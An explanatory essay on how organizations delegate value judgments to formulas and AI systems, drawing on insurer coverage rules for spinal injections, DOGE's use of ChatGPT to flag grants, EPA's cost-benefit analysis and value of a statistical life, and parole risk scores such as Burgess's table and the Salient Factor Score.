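# How Efficiency Incentives Shape Which Ethical Judgments Are Delegated to Machines

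## What it means to hand a value judgment to a machine

A value judgment is a decision that depends on what matters and how much, as well as on what is true. Hospitals, courts, insurers and government agencies make such judgments every day when they choose which patients to treat, which defendants to release before trial or how much to spend on preventing a death. Delegation means letting a formula, a rule or a machine settle a judgment that a person would otherwise make, whether or not a person signs off on the result. Organizations delegated judgments long before computers existed, using prices, point scores and written rules. In the 2020s they also began to use large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text. These models can read a case file and return a recommendation with reasons, so they can take over judgments that nobody had managed to write down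 as a formula.

### The facts and the values in one decision

Suppose a patient has back pain that runs down one leg. The doctor proposes an epidural steroid injection, which puts an anti-inflammatory drug into the space around the spinal cord, and an insurer has to decide whether to pay. In the United States, one injection costs more than $1,000 on average and can cost $5,000, according to *Commonly used interventional procedures for non-cancer chronic spine pain*, a clinical guideline in the BMJ (Busse, Genevay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025).

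Part of the insurer's decision is the factual question of whether the injection will help, and the evidence is mixed. *Epidural steroid injections for chronic back pain* (American Academy of Neurology, 2025) reviewed 90 studies and found that, among people with a pinched spinal nerve, 24% more of those who had the injection reported reduced pain for up to three months than of those who did not. Busse and colleagues drew on a pooled analysis of 81 trials and concluded that, for chronic pain of this kind, a steroid injection with local anaesthetic probably gives little or no more relief than a sham procedure, which imitates the treatment without delivering it. These findings probably differ partly because of what the injection was compared with, since patients may feel better after a sham injection too. *Effectiveness of Epidural Steroid Injections in Lumbar Radiculopathy* (Khan and Malone,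 2026) still describes the longer-term effects as unclear, and it found the trials too different to pool. Better trials could narrow all of these disagreements.

Better trials could not settle the rest. Someone must still decide how much relief, lasting how long, is worth the price and the risks, which include a roughly 1.4% chance of puncturing the membrane around the spinal cord and, very rarely, paralysis. Someone must also decide whether it is worse to refuse an injection that would have worked or to pay for one that does nothing. Let p be the probability that the injection will help, a the harm of wrongly refusing it, and b the harm of wrongly paying for it. Refusing has an expected harm of p × a, and paying has an expected harm of (1 − p) × b, so the insurer should pay whenever p is greater than b / (a + b). An insurer that considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wasted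 payment should pay at any probability above 25%, while one that considers the wasted payment three times as bad should pay only above 75%, even if both employ the same doctors and read the same trials. The cut-off at which an organization acts is its threshold, and every threshold implies some ratio of a to b, even if nobody wrote it down.

Busse and colleagues were unusually careful to keep the two parts of the question apart. Before their panel of clinicians, methodologists and four patients saw the results, they surveyed its members on what a typical person with chronic spine pain would accept. The panel thought most such people would risk harm for a well-evidenced benefit, but almost all would decline a procedure of very uncertain effect if there was solid evidence of harm or burden. Only then did the panel look at the trials, and it recommended strongly against the injections. The survey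 mattered to the result because much of the evidence on harms was weak, and the panel's firmest negative finding was the burden of travel, discomfort and lost work. A panel that cared less about burden could have accepted all the same numbers and made a milder recommendation.

Facts can inform the value part. Busse and colleagues cite a later survey of 424 people with chronic low back pain, in which a large majority rejected steroid injections. This gives some support to the panel's guess. But letting patients' preferences decide, rather than those of taxpayers or people who pay premiums, is still a choice.

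Kozlovski (2023) argues in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* that some value questions have no right answer for data to find. Drawing on the work of Ruth Chang, he gives the example of someone choosing between a secure job in accounting and a satisfying one in music, when neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, another $500 a year would make accounting the better choice, and usually it does not. So neither job is better, but they are not equal either, because security and artistic pleasure share no common scale. The person has to commit to one without having discovered that it is best. An insurer facing such a question must still either pay or refuse. If Kozlovski is right, whoever sets the threshold is sometimes making a commitment on other people's behalf, and a more accurate model would not remove the need for one.

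### Four things an organization can delegate

A machine takes over the least judgment when it applies a settled standard to a case. Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, uses regional contractors to process its claims, and one of them, CGS, provides a checklist for the injection in *Spinal Pain Management*. The patient must have had pain for at least four weeks and either not improved with non-invasive care or been unable to tolerate it. To qualify for a repeat, the patient must have had at least a 50% improvement in pain or function, measured on the same scale as before, for at least three months. A clerk or program that compares a medical record with this list makes few value judgments, because CGS has already made them.

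Granting exceptions can take more than applying a standard. CGS has written some exceptions into its list. Patients with acute shingles pain need not wait four weeks, and a contrast allergy or pregnancy can excuse the doctor from using contrast dye. Checking for those is still a matter of applying the standard. A case the list did not foresee is harder, because somebody has to see that following the rule's wording would not serve its purpose. When a commenter on an older Medicare policy raised unusual cases, the reply was that doctors could submit additional documentation, according to a record kept by CMS, the federal agency in charge of Medicare. That works only if whoever reads the documentation is free to be persuaded by it.

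Someone also has to choose the weights and thresholds. Nothing in medicine fixes the repeat rule at 50% and three months. Cohere Health's *Epidural Steroid Injections (ESI)* (2024), a policy from a company that reviews treatment requests for insurers, has the same 50% but only two months. Capital Blue Cross' *Epidural Steroid Injections for Back Pain*, a private insurer's policy, requires that the earlier injection relieved pain and that 30 days have passed. ASIPP, a society of pain physicians with an obvious interest in the matter, told another Medicare contractor that the literature did not support the three-month condition. A threshold can also change through what looks like a minor edit. Until April 2026 the contractor Noridian required a 50% improvement in pain or function "for at least three months". Noridian's *Epidural Steroid Injections for Pain Management (L39240)* (2026) now ties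 the three months to pain and sets no duration for function. Read literally, it makes a patient who could walk properly again for six weeks eligible for a second injection.

The thresholds depend on the goal. Busse and colleagues deliberately took the perspective of the individual patient rather than that of society. Medicare, according to the report to Congress *Using clinical and cost effectiveness in Medicare* (2005), covers services that improve health outcomes whatever they cost, although expensive ones get closer scrutiny. An insurer could instead aim for the most health from a fixed budget. The same injection would be assessed differently under each goal, and applying the checklist carefully would not correct for choosing the wrong goal.

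### Weights and goals inside a design choice

Organizations usually know when they have handed a machine the job of applying a rule, because staff stop doing it. But they can hand over decisions about weights and goals without noticing, because these decisions are often built into something that looks technical.

In machine learning, the value judgment is usually hidden in the loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors and that training tries to minimise. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) treats the choice of this formula as an incentive scheme for an agent that learns imperfectly. A developer who keeps the standard formula has still chosen a scheme. Someone can also weigh the errors later, when setting the threshold that turns a probability into a decision. According to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the two methods are not interchangeable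 in practice, because changing the loss function alters what the model learns as well as how it acts on what it has learned. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), which draws on fifteen years of applied work in government, concludes that objective functions, fairness criteria and resource thresholds are political decisions that belong to the people affected, not to technicians.

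With a language model, the value judgment is hidden in the prompt, and no technician need be involved. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) described such a case in a ruling on the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship. In 2025, officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new unit in the Executive Office of the President, looked for grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants that the agency's own staff had marked as unconnected with DEI and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He did not define DEI and admitted that he did not know how ChatGPT would interpret the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses and for a history of how the plastics industry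 got cities to rewrite their building codes. The agency terminated more than 1,400 grants.

The President had set the goal by executive order. Fox set a very low threshold with the words "at all", perhaps without thinking of it as a threshold, and left ChatGPT to decide what counted as DEI. The government later called ChatGPT an "intermediary step". The law-firm site SDNY Blog reports that the judge rejected this because DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion. She also found no meaningful review of whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense. The judgment was therefore legally the government's, though it seems that nobody there had given much thought to the plastics project.

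ProPublica found a similar case at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where the DOGE engineer Sahil Lavingia prompted a model to flag for cancellation every contract not "directly supporting patient care". That phrase states a goal, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give work such as hospital maintenance or record-keeping, which may or may not support patient care directly enough. Lavingia left that judgment to a model that, like him, lacked the knowledge to make it.

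The British government recently took the opposite approach with a threshold that is public, so people can dispute it. NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund, compares a medicine's cost with the quality-adjusted life years it adds, a measure that combines length and quality of life. In *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care called the acceptable cost per quality-adjusted life year "a matter of public policy" and gave ministers the power to set it, while leaving NICE in charge of its other methods. Many of the 203 respondents to the department's consultation objected, most often citing political interference. Ministers then raised the range to between £25,000 and £35,000, which NICE expects to lead to three to five more approvals a year.

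### From advice to automatic decision

An organization can hand over any of these things to different degrees. With the least delegation, a machine gives advice, and a person weighs it with everything else. With more, the machine's recommendation becomes the default, and a person signs off on it. With the most, the decision takes effect without anyone reviewing it. One procedure can combine several degrees. For example, CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes how Medicare's AI review program aims to automate approvals wherever possible but have a clinician review every refusal.

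An organization's formal arrangements are a poor guide to how much it has actually delegated. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, define delegation as adopting a machine's output into a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. By that definition, following a machine's advice can amount to full delegation. They add that under pressure of time or volume, human supervision can become a formality, because the machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default answer. To do more than approve that default, a reviewer needs time, information and a reason to disagree. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, draws on economics to make the same point. A manager can keep formal authority, which is the right to decide, while real authority goes to whoever controls the information.

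The veterans' contracts show that something as slight as the order of a list can shape a value judgment. Lavingia told reporters that no contract ended "without human review", according to *How DOGE Created an Error-Prone AI Program*, Truthout's reprint of the full article. He had handed over a list with the contracts flagged for cancellation at the top and the others below. Some staff could not see who made the final decisions. The order of such a list is only advice, but a reviewer in a hurry can treat it as the default decision.

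### Efficiency incentives

Much of that hurry came from an executive order of February 2025, which gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The order covered both the humanities grants and the veterans' contracts. One official with about two decades at the humanities agency could recall only a couple of terminated grants. The agency normally relied on expert reviewers, program officers and repeated consultation with its council, and nobody could have reviewed all of its grants that way in a month.

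An efficiency incentive is pressure to reduce the cost, time or variability of decisions. Variability is included because organizations dislike it for its own sake. Busse and colleagues cite a finding that the top tenth of American specialists in these spinal procedures perform nine times as many per patient as the bottom tenth. Differences between patients are unlikely to explain all of that gap, and an insurer will want two similar patients to get the same answer.

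Less variability is an improvement only if the common answer is a good one. A mistaken threshold, applied consistently, repeats the same error in every case it affects, whereas inconsistent doctors make different mistakes. The same is true across organizations. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite Kleinberg and Raghavan's work on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm and society can end up worse off even though each of them becomes more accurate.

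Park, citing the economists Holmström and Milgrom, notes that prudence and fairness are hard to measure and hard to write into a contract. The cost and speed of a decision are easier to measure, so an organization that rewards what it can measure will tend to get speed. Park also argues that AI is attractive even when its accuracy is imperfect, because it reduces the need for attention, search and coordination. If so, organizations may adopt AI for reasons that have little to do with how well it judges.

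Cheaper judgment is not necessarily worse, because the people whom a machine replaces have incentives too. Busse and colleagues warn that generous payment for spinal procedures may encourage doctors to perform them. They cite an analysis in which 9 of 10 reviews by specialists who perform the procedures reached positive conclusions, against 2 of 7 by other authors. A cheap, consistent rule might well do better than that. Greater efficiency can accompany better or worse judgment, and the pressure to be efficient exists in both cases.

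If organizations delegate to save money and time and to reduce variability, which value judgments will they hand over first, and how will this affect the values of the machines they use? The second question arises because a purchased model already has priorities. Park uses the term "stacked delegation" for cases where an organization delegates to a model whose limits the vendor has set and the buyer cannot change. He compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment training, the stage at which a vendor tunes a model toward chosen values. The training made the model much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it, and it shifted the weight the model gave to different stakeholders. An AI value system is a stable pattern of priorities in a model's decisions and advice, whatever produced it. When buyers keep one model and drop another, they are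 therefore also choosing between value systems, even if they compared only the price.

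## Putting a price on harm: cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis is a method for deciding whether a public action is worth taking. Analysts express its good and bad effects in money and check whether the sum is above zero. Sociologists call converting different goods and harms into one unit commensuration. It makes delegation possible because, once somebody has fixed the prices, anyone who can do the arithmetic should get the same answer. US agencies have had to prepare such analyses for their major rules since 1981. Most of the benefits the agencies found came from preventing deaths from air pollution, and in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a price on those deaths.

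### How an analysis works

EPA announced the change in a rule that limits nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines, most of which generate electricity. The analysis behind the rule is small, which makes it a convenient example. An analyst begins by listing what the rule would change. Pollution controls cost money, but they reduce nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles (PM2.5, at most 2.5 micrometres across) that contribute to illness and early death. The list also includes ammonia, which one kind of control injects into the exhaust, because some of it escapes and can form fine particles, as EPA (2026) notes in its economic impact analysis.

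Choosing which effects to count is itself a value judgment. Congress set a speed limit of 55 miles per hour in 1974 to save fuel, but the limit also reduced road deaths. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) uses this case to argue that an analysis should count every effect, intended or not. During the first Trump administration, EPA took the opposite view of a mercury rule that also reduced fine particles. It left the particle reductions out of the net benefits because the rule was aimed at mercury. The two sides disagree about whether a life saved incidentally counts as much as one saved on purpose, which air measurements cannot settle. Choosing how many years of effects to count is a similar judgment. For the turbines, EPA counted thirty years of fuel savings from a more efficient model but only eight years of changes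 in emissions.

The analyst also has to decide whose gains and losses count, a question economists call standing. A ton of carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it comes from. But in its main estimates for a 2019 power-plant rule, EPA left out benefits to people outside the United States, which made the same reduction in emissions look much less valuable.

Next come the prices. Lisa Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, describes the chain for a pollution rule: analysts estimate how emissions change people's exposure, how exposure changes their health risks, and what those changes in risk are worth in dollars. Everything up to the last link is a matter of fact, however uncertain. For deaths, the last link is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut:

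VSL = payment / risk reduction

If people would each pay $117 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $117 / 0.00001, or $11.7 million. Together, 100,000 of them would pay that amount for a change that prevents one death among them on average. The VSL doesn't measure how much money a person would accept in exchange for dying, and Hubbell and Krupnick stress that it is not the value of a human life. Economists infer it from surveys and from the choices people make about safer jobs, cars and bicycle helmets.

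Using the VSL assumes that a risk should be measured by what the people who bear it would pay to avoid it. That amount depends on what they can afford. A rich person might pay $400 for the same reduction in risk that a poor person would pay $40 for, so an agency that used separate figures would spend more to protect the rich. An agency that uses one average for everybody avoids this, but then it no longer measures the risk by what each person would pay.

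Costs and benefits also occur in different years, and analysts discount the later ones. EPA expected the stricter limits on some turbines to cost $5.68 million in 2032. Discounted to 2024, that is $4.49 million at a rate of 3% a year and $3.31 million at 7%. The rate matters more over longer periods. EPA valued the net savings from the efficient turbines at $53 million to $106 million at 3%, and at less than half as much at 7%. At a VSL of $11.7 million, avoiding a death thirty years from now is worth about $4.8 million today at 3% and $1.5 million at 7%. Discounting clearly makes sense for money, because someone could invest it in the meantime, but it is much less clear that a death matters less because it happens later.

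Finally the analyst adds everything up. If B is the benefits in year t, C the costs in that year, r the discount rate and T the last year counted, the net present value is

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed from t = 0 to t = T

A positive result means the benefits exceed the costs, and the option with the highest result is the most efficient. In the sum, a dollar gained by one person cancels a dollar lost by another, whoever they are and whether or not the winner compensates the loser. In his 1993 order on regulation, President Clinton told agencies to consider distribution and equity as well, but the formula has no term for either.

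Nobody has to reopen these questions for the next rule. The agency's economists start with an established way of listing effects, a value of a statistical life (VSL) and a discount rate, much as the Medicare clerk starts with a checklist. Someone has therefore decided how much a death matters against an electricity bill before the economists see the case.

### Why agencies began to calculate

The historian of science Theodore Porter argues that agencies took up cost-benefit analysis to defend their numbers against critics, rather than to cut the cost of making decisions. *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of his book *Trust in Numbers* (1995), follows the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and improves waterways, from the 1920s to about 1960. Early in the century, people usually accepted the Corps' numbers on its authority alone, so it had little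 need to standardize its methods. Around 1940, utility companies and railroads began to attack the numbers.

Worse trouble came from within the government, where the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation projects, and the Department of Agriculture had their own economic analyses. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's 1997 review of the book for *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how the Corps and the Bureau each calculated to suit its own mandate, while small and large farmers manipulated the results. The agencies tried to negotiate a common method. When that failed, they tried to ground their makeshift techniques in economic theory, and local office practices became general principles.

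Porter argues that agencies adopt fixed calculation when outsiders distrust them. In *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, Porter (2007) calls the result a "highly impersonal" kind of public rationality, suited to officials with little political room to manoeuvre. He told Adam Florin in an interview for the magazine Triple Canopy that many of these professionals would have preferred to make adjustments and exceptions, and would have done so with a clear conscience if skeptical outsiders had not been criticizing them. A fixed method gave them a defence and something to blame if a project went badly.

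If low cost were the main reason, agencies should have adopted fixed methods wherever they had many similar decisions to make, whether or not anyone was attacking them. If Porter is right, experts whom outsiders trust should keep their discretion even when a formula is available. The Corps' history fits his account better, since it was already assessing projects in the 1920s and the change around 1940 was in the opposition it faced.

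The accountants and actuaries of Victorian England are an even better test of Porter's claim that experts resist fixed rules when they can, because calculation was their trade and a standard method should have been easy for them to accept. After several scandals, the government tried to impose standard accounting on insurance firms. The professionals argued for relying on their skill and judgment instead, and they won. Their success supports Porter's claim. The scandals had given people plenty of reason for distrust, so it also shows that distrust leads to fixed rules only when critics have the power to insist on them.

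The method could also be slower than the alternative. In 1973 a federal appeals court refused to make EPA prepare a quantified cost-benefit analysis for its standards on new industrial plants, according to Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a law firm advisory. The judge cited the deadlines Congress had set and the difficulty, perhaps the impossibility, of quantifying cleaner air. According to Hubbell and Krupnick, EPA and other federal science bodies have since spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research into fine particles and health. An agency that only wanted to spend less on its decisions would hardly have chosen this method.

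Cost does explain some of the shortcuts. When the EPA could not run a full model of how pollution spreads, it multiplied the tons of pollution avoided by an average benefit per ton. If efficiency includes making decisions less variable, it is also hard to separate from distrust, because critics attack inconsistent numbers. Porter's evidence is a handful of cases that he chose himself, and he does not count the agencies that came under attack but did not start calculating. On this evidence, distrust better explains why agencies committed themselves to a calculation, and cost helps explain which calculation they used.

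Fixed rules are more than a defensive trick. Porter told Florin that they enforce "a kind of equality", an argument that reformers also made for scoring prisoners for parole. He warned against idealizing a welfare office where a few officials give out benefits according to their own sense of need, because they may respond to the suffering of people near them and neglect people who seem different.

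Jimmy Carter told agencies to analyse the costs of their major rules, and in 1981 Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12,291 went much further. For every rule with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, agencies had to describe the costs and benefits, including those they could not price, and they could not publish the rule until the White House budget office had reviewed it. Critics thought the real purpose was to delay regulation. Reagan may well have distrusted the agencies' judgment and also wanted fewer rules, and the order served both purposes. Bill Clinton kept the system in 1993, as did Barack Obama in 2011, and Donald Trump extended it to more agencies in 2025.

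*Thinking like an Economist* (2022), by the sociologist Elizabeth Popp Berman, helps explain how the method reached agencies that faced no opposition from railroads. In the 1960s, analysts from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, brought the Defense Department their techniques for comparing weapons. President Johnson then ordered other departments to budget in the same way. His budgeting system did not last, but the analysis offices it created did, and new schools of public policy trained people to staff them. These people, many of them liberals, took a good policy to be an efficient one, and came to see arguments from rights or equality as special pleading. On this account, agencies also use cost-benefit analysis because they employ people who think in terms of efficiency.

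Popp Berman also argues that Democrats scaled back their ambitions to satisfy the method, while Reagan and his Republican successors appealed to efficiency mainly when it helped their own goals. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes a more recent reversal, in which progressives cite the enormous estimated benefits of clean-air rules and conservatives question the calculations.

### What a price leaves out

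Some objections to cost-benefit analysis depend little on its result. In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens argued that a common unit turns differences of kind into differences of amount. This makes comparison easier by discarding information, and people then find it harder to argue about what was discarded. Some things also matter to people partly because they refuse to trade them. Espeland studied a dam proposed by the Bureau of Reclamation in Arizona that would have flooded much of a Yavapai reservation. The Yavapai held that no payment could replace the land, but putting any figure on it, however large, implies that some payment would make up for the loss.

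The VSL has a similar problem. Many of the choices used to estimate it involve risks that people accept for themselves, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay. Someone who lives downwind of a power plant has not agreed to the risk in this way. If the two risks are equally large, the VSL assigns them the same value, although many people think it matters who imposed a risk and whether the people exposed agreed to it.

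Congress kept such pricing out of much of the Clean Air Act. The Act requires EPA to set national limits on common pollutants at levels that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. In 2001, the Supreme Court confirmed that EPA may not consider costs when it sets these limits. The law firm Arnold & Porter suggests that Congress understood how strongly people recoil from putting a price on life.

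Defenders of the method reply that harms without a price tend to count as zero. Robinson argues that EPA's new policy of leaving out the health benefits while it looks for a better method "promotes a false sense that they are zero". For example, Trump administration officials recently said that ending greenhouse gas limits for cars and trucks would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. McDonald (2026) found in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’* that this figure includes none of the benefits of the limits, and that by one of EPA's own calculations the repeal could cost billions.

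EPA tightened its limits on mercury and other toxic metals from power plants in 2024 and withdrew the changes in February 2026. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) compares EPA's analyses of the two decisions, both covering 2028 to 2037. In 2024 EPA estimated compliance costs of $790 million, health benefits of $260 million from less ozone and fine particles, and climate benefits of $130 million. It could not price the effects of the mercury itself. Costs exceeded the priced benefits by $400 million, but EPA adopted the rule anyway. It said that the unpriced benefits were significant, especially for people who eat a lot of fish, and the Act allowed it to base the decision on what control technology could achieve at reasonable cost. In 2026 EPA still could not price the effects of mercury and expected the repeal to raise mercury emissions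 by 23% in 2030. It reported savings of $670 million without subtracting any health or climate costs.

So the defenders are right that leaving a harm unpriced is dangerous, but they overstate the case when they say it will count for nothing. Mercury had no price in either year. In 2024 officials judged the harm serious enough to outweigh a $400 million loss, and two years later their successors gave it hardly any weight. When a harm has no price, the people in charge decide how much it counts, and that may change after the next election.

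### EPA stops pricing cleaner air

In its 2024 proposal for the turbine rule, EPA estimated up to $670 million in long-term health benefits from less ozone and fine particles, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The final rule of January 2026 reduces emissions by much less than the proposal would have and includes no such estimate. EPA wrote that its earlier practice had given the public "a false sense of precision". The agency said it would keep estimating tons of pollution but would not put a dollar value on the health effects of fine particles and ozone until it was "confident enough in the modeling".

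EPA objected that it had often published single figures when the evidence supported only a range, and that its average benefit per ton ignored where the pollution went and how many people lived there. It added that the effects of fine particles are less certain at concentrations below the national limits, which more of the country now meets. EPA also pointed out that cuts in fine particles and ozone had accounted for most or all of the priced benefits of many rules aimed at something else.

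The complaint about precision has some merit. When EPA tightened the national limit on fine particles in 2024, it promised in its press release up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032 and as much as $77 for every dollar spent. Robinson, describing the same rule, gives costs of about $590 million and benefits of over $22 billion. EPA had drawn its range from two different studies of pollution and mortality, and people who read only the press release saw the top of it. But even the lower figure is more than 35 times the cost, and the obvious remedy is to publish the whole range.

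Hubbell and Krupnick say that EPA already did so in its analyses. Its software for estimating health benefits, BenMAP, produces a range of results as well as a central estimate, and after advice from the National Academies the agency surveyed experts about the uncertainty in the link between fine particles and death. On low concentrations, they answer that a national limit reflects a policy choice about safety and does not mark a level below which the air is harmless. Expert panel reviews have consistently supported a straight-line relationship between fine particles and deaths, with no safe threshold, although EPA has acknowledged more uncertainty about the shape of that relationship at low levels. On the VSL, they cite a recent OECD review of 277 studies from 49 countries. They do not directly answer the complaint about averages per ton, which seems to me the strongest of EPA's technical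 points.

Hubbell has a stake in this argument, since he led the EPA team that developed BenMAP. But anyone can check the pair's main objection, that EPA did not hold its cost estimates to the same standard, against EPA's own document. EPA lists discount rates among the uncertainties that undermine the health figures, yet it discounts the costs at 3% and 7%. For smaller turbines, it lacked the data to estimate the cost of the required controls, so it used the cost of a different technology and noted that the result was probably too high. EPA published rough estimates for costs it was unsure about but no numbers for uncertain health benefits.

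The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks that critics have exaggerated the consequences. The Act bases the turbine limits on the best available technology, and the cost-benefit analysis is a separate exercise that the President requires. EPA did not set the limits by comparing costs with a health benefit of zero, which would have been unlawful. This correction is fair for the turbines but less reassuring about the mercury repeal. Hart-Curran reports that in the repeal EPA argued it should weigh costs against public health benefits when deciding whether tighter limits were "necessary". EPA pointed to the low cancer risk from the metals and did not quantify the effects of the extra ozone and fine particles.

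The missing prices matter more for some rules than for others. Including the 2024 health and climate figures would probably not have turned the mercury repeal into a net loss, since they come to $390 million against $670 million in savings. Health benefits did make that difference for the repeal of greenhouse gas limits on power plants. The Buckeye Institute's *Public Comment on U.S. EPA’s Proposed Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Standards* (2025) complained that EPA's own analysis in June 2025 had shown a net loss of $110 billion because it included $130 billion in lost health benefits. Without them, the same analysis would have shown a gain of about $20 billion. The institute considered the loss a flawed conclusion and objected that the benefits assumed full compliance with limits that EPA considered infeasible. EPA stopped pricing such benefits seven months after the analysis and repealed the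 limits in September 2026. EPA had a strong reason to dislike the calculation, though the timing does not prove that this was its motive.

### Who can hold an agency to its own numbers

A cost-benefit calculation restrains the organization that uses it only if someone else can insist on it. The Corps faced railroads and rival agencies that would have challenged any missing figure. EPA's duty to analyse benefits comes mainly from presidential orders, and the 1993 order states that nobody can enforce it in court. According to his law firm, Bracewell (2026), Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR that the agency must consider both costs and benefits but that no enforceable requirement specifies how. That left only the White House, which wanted to eliminate the rules, to insist on the full calculation.

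EPA has in effect taken back the discretion that the method had removed. It has promised to have outside experts review any new technique, but it has not said what would make it "confident enough", so it can decide when to resume. Robinson doubts that it will resume soon, given the cuts to its staff and budget. Years earlier, Porter had told Florin that "there's certainly power in having the authority to deviate from the rules". His thesis concerned officials who gave up that power because they were too weak to keep it. In 2026 EPA had the President's support, and it used doubts about the numbers as a reason to calculate less. Such doubts had once pushed the Corps toward stricter calculation.

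The courts may still supply the missing pressure. In March 2026 environmental groups and the oil and gas industry both challenged the turbine rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026). Health organizations and a coalition of states challenged the mercury repeal that month. According to National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026), challengers will likely argue that an agency acts unlawfully if it entirely ignores an important aspect of a problem, and that EPA has long had the tools to estimate these benefits. By late June the parties to the mercury case had filed no significant arguments on the merits.

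EPA has had a harder time removing a limit written into law. *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* (King, 2026) reports that in June the federal appeals court in Washington declined EPA's request to revoke the 2024 limit on fine particles. EPA now has until early 2027 to put the limit into effect, according to *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules* (Silva, 2026). The agency must therefore enforce a limit on fine particles even though it declines to put a dollar value on reducing them. Congress had told EPA to protect health without weighing the cost, so dropping the dollar values did not weaken that duty.

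Because the method's procedures are public, people outside EPA can also do the calculation. In November 2026 Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, whose authors include Hubbell, estimated that the finished and proposed rollbacks of rules for cars and power plants would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the power-plant repeal alone, it estimated that the lost health benefits would be more than double the savings EPA claimed. Opponents can present such figures to judges and voters, but EPA does not have to answer them in its own analysis, whereas it would have had to answer its own economists.

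## Scoring people by risk

A cost-benefit analysis deals with people in large numbers, and nobody knows in advance whose death a cleaner power plant will prevent. Courts, prisons and lenders have to decide about particular people, and many of them use a risk score, a number computed from recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely they are to do or suffer something. How well a score predicts is a factual question, but choosing what to predict, which facts to allow, and how high a score must be before the organization acts requires value judgments.

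### Burgess's parole table

In the 1920s, Illinois law set a wide range for most prison sentences, and the state's parole board decided when within that range to release each prisoner. Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, looked for a way to predict which prisoners would keep to the terms of their release. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003), a legal history of prediction in American criminal justice, describes the study he published in 1928. Burgess used the records of 3,000 paroled men, 1,000 from each of the state's three main prisons for men, to examine 22 facts about each man. These included his offence, work record, age, father's nationality and "social type", such as farm boy, gangster or hobo. For each fact, Burgess compared how often the men in each category had violated parole.

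Burgess then turned 21 of these factors into a score. A man got one point for each factor that put him in a group with a below-average violation rate. At the prison in Joliet, for example, 28.4% of all parolees had violated parole, compared with 16.7% of the farm boys and 70.5% of the hobos, so a farm boy got a point and a hobo did not. Of the men with 16 to 21 points, 1.5% had violated parole, compared with 76% of those with two to four points.

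Those figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Burgess tested the score on the same 3,000 men whose records he had used to build it. Some of the patterns he found must have been due to chance. Drug addicts had a parole violation rate of 83.3% at Joliet but 4.3% at Pontiac, probably because there were few of them or because people used the label differently in the two places. Some labels also contained the judgment that the score was meant to replace. Whoever recorded a man as a "ne'er-do-well", meaning that he seemed "never willing or able for any length of time to be law abiding", was already predicting his behavior.

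### The Salient Factor Score

The US Board of Parole, later the US Parole Commission, decided when to release federal prisoners. *Parole Decision-Making* (Hoffman and Beck, 1974) explains how the board's research director and his assistant built the Salient Factor Score, which the board began using in this form in November 1973. They tested 66 variables against what happened to 902 people in the two years after they left federal prison in early 1970. They then chose nine of the variables that predicted the outcome.

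| Item | Points | Success with most points | Success with no points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few or no prior convictions | 0–2 | 89% | 60% |
| Few or no prior incarcerations | 0–2 | 81% | 57% |
| Aged 18 or over at first commitment | 0–1 | 71% | 57% |
| Current offence did not involve car theft | 0–1 | 73% | 53% |
| No earlier parole revoked | 0–1 | 73% | 52% |
| No history of opiate or barbiturate use | 0–1 | 70% | 54% |
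| Finished high school or equivalent | 0–1 | 73% | 64% |
| Worked or studied for six of the last 24 months in the community | 0–1 | 72% | 61% |
| Plans to live with spouse or children | 0–1 | 83% | 63% |

The points add up to a score from 0 to 11. Hoffman and Beck then tested the score on 1,581 other people, a check Burgess had not made. It predicted slightly less well than on the original group, as they expected. Of those who scored 0 to 3, 55% succeeded, compared with 91% of those who scored 9 to 11. Earlier research had found that more sophisticated formulas predicted new cases no better than simple points, and clerks make fewer mistakes when they only have to add.

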